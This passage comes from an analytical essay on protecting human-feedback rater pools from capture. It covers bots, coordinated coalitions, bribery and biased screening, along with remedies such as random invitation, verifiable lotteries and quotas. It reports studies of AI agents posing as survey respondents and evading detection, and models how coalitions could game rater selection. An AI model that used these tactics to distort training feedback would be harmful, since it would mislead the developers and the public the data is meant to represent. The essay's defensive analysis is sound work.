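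It is easier for an AI agent to complete a survey than to stay on a platform for months. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent that answers a survey after a person gives it the link from one that joins a managed panel and takes part repeatedly without help. Westwood showed that an agent could complete a survey. On a platform such as Prolific, it would also need a credible account history and have to evade checks that compare its device and behaviour across many surveys. Rothschild and colleagues object that Westwood withheld his code, so others can't test it. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply in May 2026.

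For the field study *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a team led by Andrew Gordon, who works for Prolific, recruited 5,200 people from ten platforms and looked directly for AI agents. They detected automation in 11% to 16% of responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), and in at most 1% from every other platform. The MTurk responses were poor and inconsistent, more like those of old scripted bots than of language models. Differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of agents. MTurk is still relevant to preference data because Anthropic recruited some of its raters there in 2022.

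Prolific paid for the study and built the detector. In a trial, it identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The AI surveys came from four commercial products and an agent that Prolific had made. This is good evidence that the detector catches ordinary agents, but weaker evidence about agents designed to evade it. Westwood objected that outsiders can't check the results because Prolific hasn't released the tool. The study also used participants with high approval ratings, so it may have missed agents on newer accounts.

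Another field study is less reassuring. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that the share of participants who failed its tests for AI ranged from 6% to 41% across seven platforms, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. This range suggests that the choice of platform matters a great deal. Van der Stigchel and colleagues had earlier suspected bots in their own data from Prolific. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they conceded that their evidence was insufficient, but they still consider online behavioral studies vulnerable.

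Researchers know that agents can do the work, but disagree about how many already do. A scripted bot that answers at random adds noise to preference data without favouring any opinion, but a hundred agents that follow the same instruction form a coalition, even in a pool of 10,000. The account market could also help them past the obstacle that Rothschild and colleagues describe, because a real person's account may come with a credible history.

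Real people who use AI could have a similar effect by accident. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3% of participants on Prolific said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. If a third of raters asked the same chatbot which output was better, that chatbot's opinions would strongly influence the new model.

### What could protect the pool

Of the common remedies, only random invitation limits how many genuine supporters a movement can bring in. According to 404 Media, Westwood recommends that researchers consider sampling from lists of addresses or registered voters. If 5% of people accept, an AI developer would have to send 200,000 letters to recruit ten volunteers for each of 1,000 seats, and two million to recruit 100 per seat, the level that Flanigan and colleagues simulated. A developer with users worldwide would also have to decide which countries' lists to use, and might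 not get the access to population registers that a public assembly has.

A probability-based panel would spread the cost over many projects. This is a standing group that a survey organisation recruits by random invitation and can call on repeatedly. A developer could hold its lottery among the members whenever it needed new raters. However, members who stay for years are easier for a briber to find, and those who leave may differ from those who stay. The organisation would need to keep inviting new people at random and refuse anyone who asked to join.

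CloudResearch, which runs a survey platform, requires a government ID and a matching selfie before anyone can take part. It acknowledges that agents could use stolen identities or compromised accounts, but argues that this is much harder on a large scale. Checking for repeated faces and documents should stop one person from opening 40 accounts in their own name, but people could still pass the check and then rent out their accounts. To catch that, a platform would have to ask for a new selfie at unpredictable times during the work, and even then the account owner could sit beside the person doing it.

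More frequent checks would be more intrusive. On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in European countries about Outlier's tracking and biometric checks. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale AI rejected the allegations and that regulators have not established any wrongdoing. Strict checks may also deter people who are cautious about giving a company their face and documents, skewing the pool in a new way. They would not stop a movement whose supporters are all real people working honestly under their own names and accounts.

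A developer that keeps open recruitment could instead treat the recruitment channel as a feature and set a quota on it. If each advertisement, referral link or vendor could supply at most 50 of the 1,000 raters, then a video that brought in 30,000 people would fill no more than 50 seats. The platform should record how each person arrived rather than ask them, because members of a coalition would lie. Even then, supporters could evade the quota by typing the platform's address by hand after watching the video, or by splitting up among twenty links.

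Channel caps can also make some people's chances of selection high enough that lying becomes worthwhile. Suppose a panel needs 54 young rural men, and all but five of those in the pool came through a channel capped at 50 seats. At least four seats must then go to the other five men, so their average chance of selection is at least 80%. Anyone who falsely claimed the same profile and signed up by another route would compete with only five people for those seats. A developer would have to test each cap for such effects before the draw.

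Combining the two kinds of recruitment would limit the damage further. A developer could reserve 800 of its 1,000 seats for people invited at random and fill the other 200 from an open call. If a movement with 0.1% of the population took every open seat and 2% of the reserved ones, it would hold 216 seats, which is far from a majority but 216 times its share of the population. With random invitation alone, it would have 20 seats. On contested political questions, the developer would therefore do better to invite all its raters at random and keep open recruitment for work that needs specialists, such as checking whether a model gave the right dose of a medicine.

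## Screening, removal and drop-out

Random invitation limits what an outside movement can do, but it doesn't restrain the organiser. A developer or its vendor sets the entry test, runs the draw and can dismiss people afterwards. An organiser that uses these powers to keep people who agree with it is capturing the data when raters stand in for the public, though the same selection is ordinary management when raters only apply the designers' own judgement.

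### How developers have chosen raters

The best-documented cases of screening date from 2022 and 2023. OpenAI gave InstructGPT applicants an agreement test with a rough cut-off of 75%. Meta assessed candidates for Llama 2, an open model from 2023, partly on their answers about sensitive topics. At Peking University, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) kept 70 of about 200 candidates to rate outputs for *Safe RLHF*, a method for training models to be both helpful and harmless.

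According to Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic chose raters who wrote well, expecting them to better judge which responses were helpful and harmless. They report agreement rates of 63% among Anthropic's raters and 76% among OpenAI's, whom OpenAI had screened for agreement with one another. Another team relied on a "super group" of raters who often agreed with experts.

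Screening raters for agreement with one another can favour a coalition. Suppose 100 candidates take a long test on questions that divide honest people evenly, and 30 of them have agreed on their answers in advance. Each of the 30 will match the other candidates about 65% of the time on average, while each honest candidate will match the others about 50% of the time. A pass mark of 60% would keep the coalition and reject nearly everyone else.

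Recent documents contain less about such tests. In his 2025 survey, Chalkidis looked for details of how each developer hired, selected and prepared its raters, and found few. Vendors such as Mercor also do some of the screening now, so a developer could end up with a slant it didn't choose.

### How removal undoes a fair draw

Suppose a lottery draws 100 raters whose views on inheritance tax mirror the public's. Sixty prefer the output that sets out both sides, and 40 prefer the one that argues for the tax. The developer's staff also favour the tax. They give the raters a test with 15 questions on grammar, facts and following instructions, and five on politics. To stay, raters must match the staff's answers on at least 15 of the 20 questions.

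In this hypothetical example, all raters match the staff 90% of the time on the ordinary questions. On the political ones, raters who favour advocacy still match 90% of the time, but those who favour balance match only 10%.

| | Prefer balance | Prefer advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn by the lottery | 60 | 40 |
| Chance of passing the test | 37% | 99% |
| Left after the test | 22 | 40 |

After the test, 64% of the panel favors the advocacy output, up from 40%. A reward model trained on the original panel would have scored the balanced output 0.41 higher than the advocacy output. A model trained on the panel after the test would score the advocacy output about 0.58 higher, although three quarters of the test questions had nothing to do with politics.

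Drawing replacements doesn't correct the skew if they have to take the same test. Even if the developer refilled every quota on age, sex and education, about 64% of the panel would still favour advocacy. In general, the test multiplies the odds of one view against another by the ratio of their pass rates, however fair the lottery is.

The theorems on manipulation cover only a person's chance of being drawn. Even under Goldilocks, if a test fails everyone with a certain opinion, those people have no chance of influencing the model.

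A developer can get the same result by keeping the raters and deleting their ratings. Chalkidis writes that teams may filter the data after collecting it, for example by excluding outliers, and finds that developers document this step poorly. If an "outlier" is a rating that differs from most others, the filter removes minority opinions along with mistakes.

### The case for screening

Some raters do need to be removed. Lodoen and Orchard point out that poor feedback can make the trained model worse. An unscreened pool may include rented accounts and bots. If 20 of the 100 raters in the inheritance-tax example clicked at random, the 60–40 split in favour of balance would shrink to about 58–42. Removing them would bring the ratings closer to what the public thinks.

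A developer can catch careless raters without testing their opinions. It could show each rater ten earlier comparisons again, with the two outputs swapped, and require the same choice in at least eight. Someone who clicks at random would pass about 5% of the time. Someone who repeats their choice 90% of the time would pass 93% of the time, whichever side they take. However, members of a disciplined coalition would also pass, as would an AI agent with a good memory.

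Requiring raters to agree with experts is sensible when a question has a right answer, such as the dose of a medicine. When there is no right answer, a disagreement may reflect how the developer asked the question. Dai and colleagues had raters rank outputs separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, because the two often conflict. If a developer asks only which output is better overall, a rater who cares more about safety than the staff do can seem inattentive.

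It also helps to hold the test before the lottery. The organiser then has to decide who is eligible without knowing who will win a seat, and can compare pass rates across groups before the draw. A political test would still skew the pool, but the organiser couldn't use it to remove particular people after an unwelcome draw.

### What a public lottery can show

Assembly organisers can already partly answer suspicions about the draw by holding a public lottery, in which machines draw balls to pick one panel from a published list of m panels. *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia, 2021) sets two requirements for such a lottery. Observers should be able to see each person's chance of selection without thinking hard about probability, which they can do by counting the panels that include that person. They should also be able to check that the draw follows those chances,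 which they can do by watching the balls come out.

Making the list introduces rounding errors. The software for Leximin might give a panel a probability of 0.0016, but a list of 1,000 equally likely panels can include it only once or twice, for a probability of 0.001 or 0.002. These errors could add up for someone who appears on hundreds of panels. Flanigan and colleagues proved that organisers can round the probabilities so that nobody's chance changes by more than

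k/m

With 30 seats and 1,000 panels, the limit on error is three percentage points, and adding one lottery digit reduces it to 0.3. Actual errors can be much smaller. In 11 real pools, lists of 1,000 panels that researchers had optimised for this purpose lowered the smallest chance of selection by at most 0.21 points.

Baharav and Flanigan proved that rounding weakens the manipulation bounds for Goldilocks only by an amount of the same order as the rounding error. Their theorem also preserves the guarantee for the lowest selection chances if there are at least n√n panels, or about 32,000 for a pool of 1,000. In their tests, 1,000 panels were enough.

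MaxEntropy requires a different method, because it spreads its probability over far too many panels to list. De Azevedo and Gölz instead run the algorithm m times and publish the resulting panels. With probability at least 1 − δ, nobody's chance on the list then differs from their true chance by more than

√((ln(2n) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

For 1,000 people, 10,000 panels and δ = 1%, the bound on the sampling error is about 2.5 percentage points. With 100 seats per panel, someone with a true 10% chance of selection might therefore appear on anywhere from 7.5% to 12.5% of the panels. The k/m bound for an explicit lottery over the same number of panels would be one percentage point. The sampling error shrinks as 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many panels.

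The gap can close for the larger panels that an AI developer might want, because the sampling bound doesn't depend on the panel size, k. With 1,000 seats, 10,000 people and 100,000 panels, k/m is one point and the sampling bound is about 0.85 points. Sampling also doesn't change anyone's overall chance of selection, since making a random list and picking one panel from it at random is equivalent to running MaxEntropy once.

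A dishonest organiser can still rig the list of panels, for example by putting an ally on 990 of 1,000. Observers can count those panels, but Flanigan and colleagues concede that observers can't tell whether the quotas made this necessary. The organiser could plausibly blame the quotas, because they often do make somebody almost certain of a seat.

Outsiders could check the excuse if they had the quotas, the code and an anonymised copy of the pool. MaxEntropy makes this easier because the quotas and the pool determine the whole distribution. De Azevedo and Gölz say this leaves organisers no room for discretion. An organiser using MaxEntropy could still generate a thousand lists in private and publish the one it liked best.

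### Randomness that the organiser can't choose

To prevent this, the software has to take its random numbers from a source outside the organiser's control. Lee and Hsiao (2020), in *Practical and Verifiable Electronic Sortition*, propose a way to do it:

1. Everyone who registers sends the server a string of characters and gets a signed receipt.
2. The server combines all the strings into one short fingerprint. Changing or leaving out a string would change the fingerprint.
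3. The server runs the fingerprint through a calculation that takes longer than registration stays open, and uses the output to seed the draw.
4. Each person checks that the fingerprint includes their string and that the output is correct. These checks are much faster than the calculation.

The delay in the third step stops people from trying different strings until one makes them win. The scheme is a preliminary design for drawing individuals, but a developer could use the same output to seed an algorithm that draws whole panels. The scheme doesn't show that each string came from a different person, so the developer would still need identity checks.

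Several parties could also supply the randomness together. In *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems*, a 2020 design for courts, each stakeholder picks a secret number and commits to it before the draw by signing a scrambled version of it. For a panel of raters, the stakeholders could be the developer, the vendor and a few outside groups. Lee and Hsiao warn that a participant in such schemes can block the draw by withholding a confirmation. The developer would therefore need to decide in advance what happens if somebody refuses to reveal their number.

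### What a developer could publish

An AI developer has to protect its raters' privacy and avoid giving bribers a list of targets. Removing names from a table of features isn't enough, because anyone who knew a rater's age, education and neighbourhood might still recognise them. In the Healthy Democracy pool, at least 165 of the 239 volunteers had a combination of features that no other volunteer had. A developer could publish the panels as lists of random codes, tell each rater only their own code, and let an independent auditor see the features.

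*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) describes a system in which even the organiser doesn't know who holds which token. People attend an event in person, and each receives one anonymous digital token. The organiser publishes the tokens and uses a public source of randomness to draw some of them. Only the holder of a token can recognise it. Because each person gets only one, the system would also stop someone from entering under 40 accounts. But a developer has to pay its raters and know enough about them to fill quotas, so it could probably adopt only part of the system.

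Publishing the draw doesn't show what happens to the winners afterward, so a developer could also publish a final status for each code on the winning panel, such as finished, left or removed, with a general reason for each removal. Raters could check their own entries and object to false ones. The developer should also report how many tasks it offered each code, because it can keep people on the panel but send them no work.

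The developer could also report, in total, how the people it removed had answered contested questions. In the inheritance-tax example, at least 37 of the 38 people who failed the test would have preferred the balanced output, compared with 60% of the original panel. Publishing that figure would expose the problem without revealing any individual rater's opinion. The developer would have to collect the answers before the test, and the auditor would have to confirm them.

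### Replacing people who leave

Raters also leave by choice, and some groups leave more often than others. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) collected data from 25 American and Canadian assemblies in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*. Dropping out was especially common among the young, the least educated, Indigenous people, members of racial minorities and people in less stable housing. These departures can break quotas that the lottery had met.

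Organisers therefore choose alternates to replace members who drop out at the last minute, but they have to choose them before they know who will leave. Assos and colleagues use records of earlier assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, then simulate 300 possible sets of departures. Their algorithm picks the alternates who, on average, would bring the panel closest to its quotas.

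In simulations of three US assemblies using the true chances of dropping out, the algorithm did as well with half as many alternates as panel members as it would have if it could choose replacements from the whole remaining pool. On the departures that really happened, a version that assumed everyone was equally likely to leave did better in two of the three assemblies, probably because the estimated chances of dropping out were inaccurate.

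Using alternates can also create a new way to manipulate selection. The algorithm chooses them without randomness, so someone who can guess which profile it will select may guarantee themselves a place as an alternate by claiming that profile. Assos and colleagues suggest a lottery when several sets of alternates are equally good, but there may be only one best set. A lottery among more sets would make people's chances more equal but reduce representation somewhat.

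Their method assumes that members drop out independently, because strangers have no reason to leave together. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2026) drop this assumption. Their method uses no alternates and instead chooses a panel that should still meet its quotas after people leave. It works like a game between two players. One adjusts each volunteer's chance of being on the panel, within a minimum and maximum set by the organiser. The other looks for the most damaging pattern of departures, including coordinated ones, while keeping the average number of departures fixed and each person's chance of leaving close to its estimate. After many rounds, the method averages the first player's choices and draws a panel at random in a way that preserves each volunteer's averaged chance of selection.

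*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* proves that these chances stay within the organiser's limits. It also proves that, as the number of rounds grows, the expected damage to the quotas under the worst pattern of departures approaches the lowest achievable level. This second result applies before the final step, which uses the chances to select people and adds some error, especially for small quotas.

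The researchers tested the method on data from six Australian assemblies. In four, the average panel size after departures was within three seats of the target, but in one it was 4.5 seats short and in another almost 14 seats over. Finding the worst coordinated pattern of departures took too much computation, so these tests simulated only independent ones. Keeping everyone's chances closer to equal made the quota violations worse.

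### When the coalition stays

Neither method would do much to counter a coalition whose members stay while others leave. Both measure damage in terms of the panel's quotas and size, so a panel with the right mix of ages and education levels counts as a success even if a movement controls most of it.

Suppose a coalition holds ten of 100 seats and makes up 10% of a large pool. If 30% of the other raters leave without being replaced, the coalition's share rises to 10/73, or 13.7%. If a fair draw from the pool fills the 27 empty seats, the coalition gains 2.7 of them on average, which brings its average share to 12.7%. Replacement reduces the coalition's gain slightly but doesn't return its share to 10%.

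The gain grows when the work continues for months. If a fifth of the other raters leave each month and the developer replaces them by fair draws, the coalition will hold about 29 seats after a year and 45 after two. Members of a political movement might well stay that long, since they have a reason to continue even when the work is dull or the pay is poor. Their persistence could also distort the estimates of who will drop out. If they share a recorded feature, people with that feature will look unusually reliable, and the software may favour them in later panels.

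A developer could reduce the problem by paying enough to keep ordinary raters, limiting how many comparisons each person may judge, and ending everyone's term on the same date. If the whole panel were replaced every three months, the coalition in this example would grow to about 15 seats, then fall back to an average of ten at the next draw. But the developer would have to train new raters each time, and every draw would give the coalition another chance to win a majority by luck.

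## Why preferences do not behave like demographic features

A developer that recruits, draws and replaces its raters fairly has determined only who does the rating, but the model learns from what those people prefer.

The theorems on manipulation assume that each person has true features, which they may misreport. This assumption is reasonable for age, because everyone has exactly one age, nobody can change theirs on request, and a passport can settle a dispute. It fits a preference for one model output over another less well. Quotas rarely cover such a preference, a rater can change it after the draw, and no record would show whether a rating was sincere.

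Quotas on age, sex and education could still protect a panel indirectly if people who share those traits tended to rate alike.

### How well demographics predict ratings

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict people's answers in six datasets of opinions and ratings. They compared its predictions when it was given no information about the person, when it was given their demographics, and when it was given some of their earlier answers. Earlier answers clearly improved the predictions in all four of the larger datasets. Demographics usually helped so little that the improvement could have been chance. The exception was a survey of Americans' opinions, in which political affiliation was a strong predictor.

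The researchers also sorted people by the values their answers implied. Two such groups captured 60% of the usable information about raters in a dataset on toxic language, and 51% in the opinion survey. These groups predicted answers better than the best demographic grouping of a similar size. Raters seem to fall into types that an ordinary sign-up form wouldn't reveal.

One of the two smaller datasets was PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). Its 1,500 participants, recruited from 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and scored the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Sorensen and colleagues' results for PRISM were too noisy to support many conclusions. Kirk and colleagues did find differences between regions. One model rose seven places in the ranking when they counted only participants in Africa, and another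 fell seven places when they counted only those in Asia. But rankings also varied a lot between random samples of 100 participants, so chance may explain part of this. Identity had some effect on what people chose to talk about, with 11% of the coefficients in that analysis statistically significant. People who typed the same question, such as whether God exists, still preferred different answers.

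Political views predict ratings of political material better than most traits, though still weakly. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), raters labelled social media posts about US elections. The strongest link was between a rater's ideology and whether they labelled a post as speculation, with a Cramér's V of 0.27 (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). For a yes-or-no label, the square of this statistic is the share of the variation that group membership accounts for, here about 7%. Education accounted for less than 2% of the variation in any label.

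Traits can also matter in combination. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four collections of ratings of offensive or hateful texts, allowing for differences between individual raters and between individual texts. In two of the collections, no rater trait had a clear effect by itself. But in one of those two, older conservatives gave lower hate-speech ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. Separate quotas on age and ideology can't control for this, because a panel of older conservatives and younger liberals could meet the same quotas as a panel of younger conservatives and older liberals.

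In a third collection, Maurer and colleagues split 4,309 raters at random into two halves with similar demographics. Both halves had rated the same texts under the same guidelines, yet only about half of the effects that stood out appeared in both. Some of this mismatch must be chance, because a weak effect can pass a statistical threshold in one half and just miss it in the other. The result still suggests that two panels could match on every quota and rate differently.

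Suppose the public is evenly divided over whether a model should argue for an inheritance tax. Half the public is young, and 55% of young people prefer the output that argues for the tax, compared with 45% of older people. This is a Cramér's V of 0.1, within the range that *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* found for education. Now suppose that people who prefer that output are twice as likely to sign up as others in their age group, and that 80% of the pool is young. About 69% of the pool then prefers the output that argues for the tax. A quota that corrected the age balance exactly would lower this only to 67%, because people with that preference would still be overrepresented within each age group.

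Demographic quotas have some value. Kirk and colleagues simulated groups of 100 participants choosing a model, then checked how well it suited other people. When one demographic group did all the choosing, people outside it tended to be less satisfied. A quota would prevent that kind of exclusion, but it would protect poorly against a movement whose members come from every demographic group.

### Traits that the organisers leave out

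A test by de Azevedo and Gölz shows what can happen to a trait without a quota. They deleted the quotas on one feature at a time, covering 554 combinations of pool and feature. For many of these combinations, column generation, which draws from a short list of panels, had zero probability of meeting the deleted quotas.

MaxEntropy always had some chance, though it was sometimes too small to show up in 100,000 draws. FairMaxEntropy also did better than column generation when both aimed for Leximin's individual chances, so making people's chances more equal doesn't seem to be the cause.

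Where column generation did as well as the maximum-entropy methods, a plain draw from the pool would usually have met the deleted quotas easily. The zeros also appeared in pools from different organisations.

A zero doesn't show how badly a panel misses a quota. Quotas often allow a range of only a few seats, so every listed panel might be just one person short. Organisers can check a feature such as age because they have the data, but a developer that has never asked its raters about a value can't tell whether the software's short list excludes every panel that would represent that value properly. This is a good reason to use MaxEntropy or FairMaxEntropy when choosing raters.

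However, even the most random lottery can do little more than reproduce the pool it draws from. Suppose 30% of the public holds some value, and a panel of 100 counts as representative if 28 to 32 of its members hold it. A plain draw from a large pool will produce such a panel about 41% of the time if 30% of the pool holds the value, but only about 0.06% of the time if 15% does.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

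The theorems also assume that each person has a true answer to report. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of outputs, then compared them again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same output both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, though with so few comparisons the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. The researchers found choices marked "slightly better" so unreliable that they tested models only on those marked "much better".

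People answer more consistently on some tasks. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had raters score how similar two outputs were in form, in meaning and overall on a five-point scale. On 24 repeats of each question, with the order of the outputs reversed, they gave the same score 16 to 19 times and never differed by more than one point. But judging similarity depends less on a person's values than judging which output is better does.

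Preferences can also change for good reasons. One rater in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) rescored some images after six months. The two sets of scores agreed moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers concluded that the rater had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people.

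Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for the same problem in PRISM. They found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of these inconsistent cases, the prompt and reply were identical. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as "non-attitudes", meaning the rater had no real preference and answered because the task required it. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed a view on the spot. One rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because neutrality can look either balanced or evasive.

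Inconsistency among honest raters helps a coalition. Suppose every honest rater has a favourite output in each pair and chooses it with the same probability each time. To repeat 68% of their choices, they must choose the favourite 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If 60% of them favour the balanced output on inheritance tax and 40% favour advocacy, only 56% will choose balance on a given day. Coalition members who follow an instruction to choose advocacy will do so every time. On a panel of 100, overturning the majority would take 17 coalition members if honest raters were perfectly consistent, but only 11 if they were this inconsistent.

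A developer might respond by using the repeat test in the last section to remove inconsistent raters. The test doesn't ask about anyone's opinions, but it may still favor some opinions over others. Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people scored how harmful prompts were. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher, out of 100, than the less consistent half. Removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this, since someone who scores most prompts near 100 has little room to vary. The developer should still compare the opinions of the raters it keeps with those of the raters it removes. Demographic quotas wouldn't fix the difference, because raters' traits explained almost none of their inconsistency.

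### How the task shapes the answer

Whoever writes the instructions can change what raters appear to prefer. Coyne gives examples of wording that assigns raters a role. Raters who are asked which output "best fits company policy" apply the developer's judgement. Asking them instead to weigh helpfulness against harm as representatives of the community gives them reason to think about what other people would want.

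Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured a similar effect in safety ratings from Peking University. The raters had judged separately which output was better overall, which was more helpful and which was safer. The researchers used each set of judgements to rank 21 principles, such as rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech. Compared with the overall ranking, the helpfulness ranking reversed the order of about 26% of the pairs of principles, and the safety ranking reversed about 32%.

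The subject of a conversation also affects which model raters prefer. PRISM asked participants to have some conversations about controversial subjects and some about anything they liked. The model Zephyr 7B ranked highly in the controversial conversations but not in the free ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse. A developer could therefore change which model wins by changing what the same raters discuss.

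Small changes in phrasing can have large effects on how people rate a prompt. For three pairs of PluriHarms prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 17% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another. In a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, about 13% of raters gave inconsistent scores when only the wording changed.

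The evidence on order is mixed. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no tendency among raters to choose the first or second of two outputs. That doesn't rule out an effect from the order of tasks, such as a rater becoming more tolerant after an hour of offensive texts. Maurer and colleagues list task order among the influences their analysis leaves out.

Pay may also affect answers, although these experiments don't show by how much. PRISM paid everyone £9 an hour, so it can't show the effect of a different rate. How a vendor pays could matter more than how much. If the vendor gives a bonus for agreeing with other raters, someone with a minority view loses money by reporting it. A coalition could then gain support from people it has never contacted, if they expect its answer to be the popular one.

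### The room that raters have

Developers can't remove all of raters' discretion by writing more rules. Buyl and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge which output each of 21 principles favoured. In 15% to 20% of comparisons, at least two principles favoured different outputs, so the rater had to decide which principle mattered more. In many others, no principle favoured either output.

Raters often went against the principles even when the principles agreed. Where at least one principle favoured an output and none opposed it, raters chose the other output 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14% to 20% of the time in the Peking University data. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh, because GPT-4o may have misapplied some principles and the researchers chose the principles themselves after the raters had finished. Anthropic had also largely told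 its raters to use their own intuitions.

The figures do show how hard it would be to spot a coalition from individual choices. If honest raters often disagree with an apparent consensus, a few more disagreements won't look suspicious. A developer would have to look for patterns across many comparisons, and even a clear pattern could reflect a sincere opinion.

### Quotas on opinions

One remedy is to ask people for their opinions when they sign up and set quotas on the answers, as Climate Assembly UK did with concern about climate change. Suppose the public is evenly divided on an inheritance tax, but 700 of the 1,000 people in a pool support it and 300 oppose it. A plain lottery for 100 seats would give opponents 30 on average. A quota would guarantee them 50 if everyone told the truth.

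| Supporters who claim to oppose the tax | Seats held by real opponents, on average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 100 | 37.5 |
| 200 | 30 |

Two hundred liars would cancel the whole benefit of the quota, as sixteen did in the climate panel. This is consistent with the theorems, whose best bounds allow a shift of order ck/n seats. With c = 200 liars, k = 100 seats and n = 1,000 people, ck/n is 20, the number of seats the opponents lose.

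Opinions are the easiest feature to fake. An applicant may need a forged document or somebody else's account to claim a false age, but can claim a false opinion with one click. Later ratings can't reliably expose the lie. If someone said they opposed a tax but chose the output in favour of it in 18 out of 20 comparisons, they probably lied or changed their mind, and the developer can't tell which. If the developer removed everyone whose ratings didn't match their form, raters would have to keep repeating their original opinion, and their ratings would add little to what the forms already recorded.

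Even honest answers can be poor guides to what people prefer. Before their conversations, PRISM's participants rated how important it was for a model to have qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. Those ratings correlated only weakly with the qualities they later gave as reasons for choosing a model. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the design of the task or the subject of the conversation may explain some of the gap. Stated opinions are probably more informative about politics, where Sorensen and colleagues found that affiliation predicted answers well, but politics is also where a movement has most to gain from lying.

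A model answers questions on thousands of subjects, and each quota protects only the view it covers. Extra quotas also make the theorems' conditions harder to meet. The earlier example had five yes-or-no features and 1,000 seats. Adding three yes-or-no questions about opinions would raise the minimum number of sign-ups for the Goldilocks theorem from 32,032 to 256,256.

Sorensen and colleagues' results suggest an alternative. A developer could have everyone in the pool rate some trial comparisons, sort people into a few groups by their answers, and set quotas on the groups. A liar would have to imitate a whole pattern of ratings, which is harder than ticking a box. However, a coalition could coach its members or have a chatbot answer as someone from the scarcest group. The developer would also have to give the same trial to a random sample of the public to learn how common each group is.

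### Lying to get in and voting to order

The theorems count lying on the form to get a seat as manipulation, but not voting as instructed once seated. Someone who wants the wages might claim a scarce profile and then rate every output sincerely, in which case the model may learn nothing unusual. A member of a political movement might fill in the form truthfully and then choose whatever the movement's leaders tell them to.

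The theorems also assume that the coalition is fixed before the draw, but raters can join one afterwards, and no selection rule can prevent that. Suppose the panel of 100 on which 11 obedient raters could overturn the majority was drawn from a pool of 1,000 by a plain lottery. Before the draw, a briber would have to pay 110 people to expect 11 of them to get seats. After the draw, paying 11 raters would be enough, if the briber could find them.

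A developer can't solve the problem by forbidding raters to change their minds. Assembly members are supposed to change theirs when they hear a good argument, and a rater who learns more about a subject may have a better preference at the end of the month than at the start. But a payment can produce the same change in the ratings.

### Deliberating in public and rating alone

Assemblies have coalitions too, but a member who wants the assembly to recommend an inheritance tax has to argue for it in front of people who may disagree or know more about the subject. Experts can correct false claims, and the other members can ask who benefits. A rater at home may only have to click on an output. Nobody responds to the choice, and the developer may never learn the reason for it.

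Buyl and colleagues draw a similar contrast between raters and judges. Judges also have discretion, but legal precedents develop gradually through individual cases, which gives other people time to review and correct them. After a developer releases a model, a bias the model learned from raters can affect millions of conversations at once.

Open discussion, however, lets a coalition persuade undecided members, and the repeat tests suggest that many people are undecided about the outputs they compare. If each of ten coalition members persuaded one undecided person, the coalition would have twenty votes on a panel where it held ten seats. Raters who work alone never hear the coalition's arguments, and separate judgements are also better evidence when a question has a right answer. Kirk and colleagues note that group deliberation may produce different results from collecting feedback individually,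 but this doesn't show which is harder to capture.

Voting conditions also affect how well bribery works. If an assembly votes by secret ballot, a member who has taken a bribe can't prove how they voted, whereas a rater at home can photograph the screen as proof.

A developer could combine the two methods on a few contested questions. A panel drawn by lottery would hear both sides, discuss them openly and then vote in secret on a general rule, such as whether the model should argue for one side in political controversies. Other raters, or an AI judge, would apply the rule to thousands of outputs. The panel could explain its decision in public, and outsiders could read the rule. But whoever applied it would have discretion in hard cases, so the developer would need to have the panel review a random sample of their choices.

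## From seats on the panel to the trained model

A coalition with 10% of the seats can have far more than 10% of the influence over what a model learns. Ordinary training counts each comparison rather than each person, so anyone who supplies more comparisons has more influence.

### When some raters do most of the work

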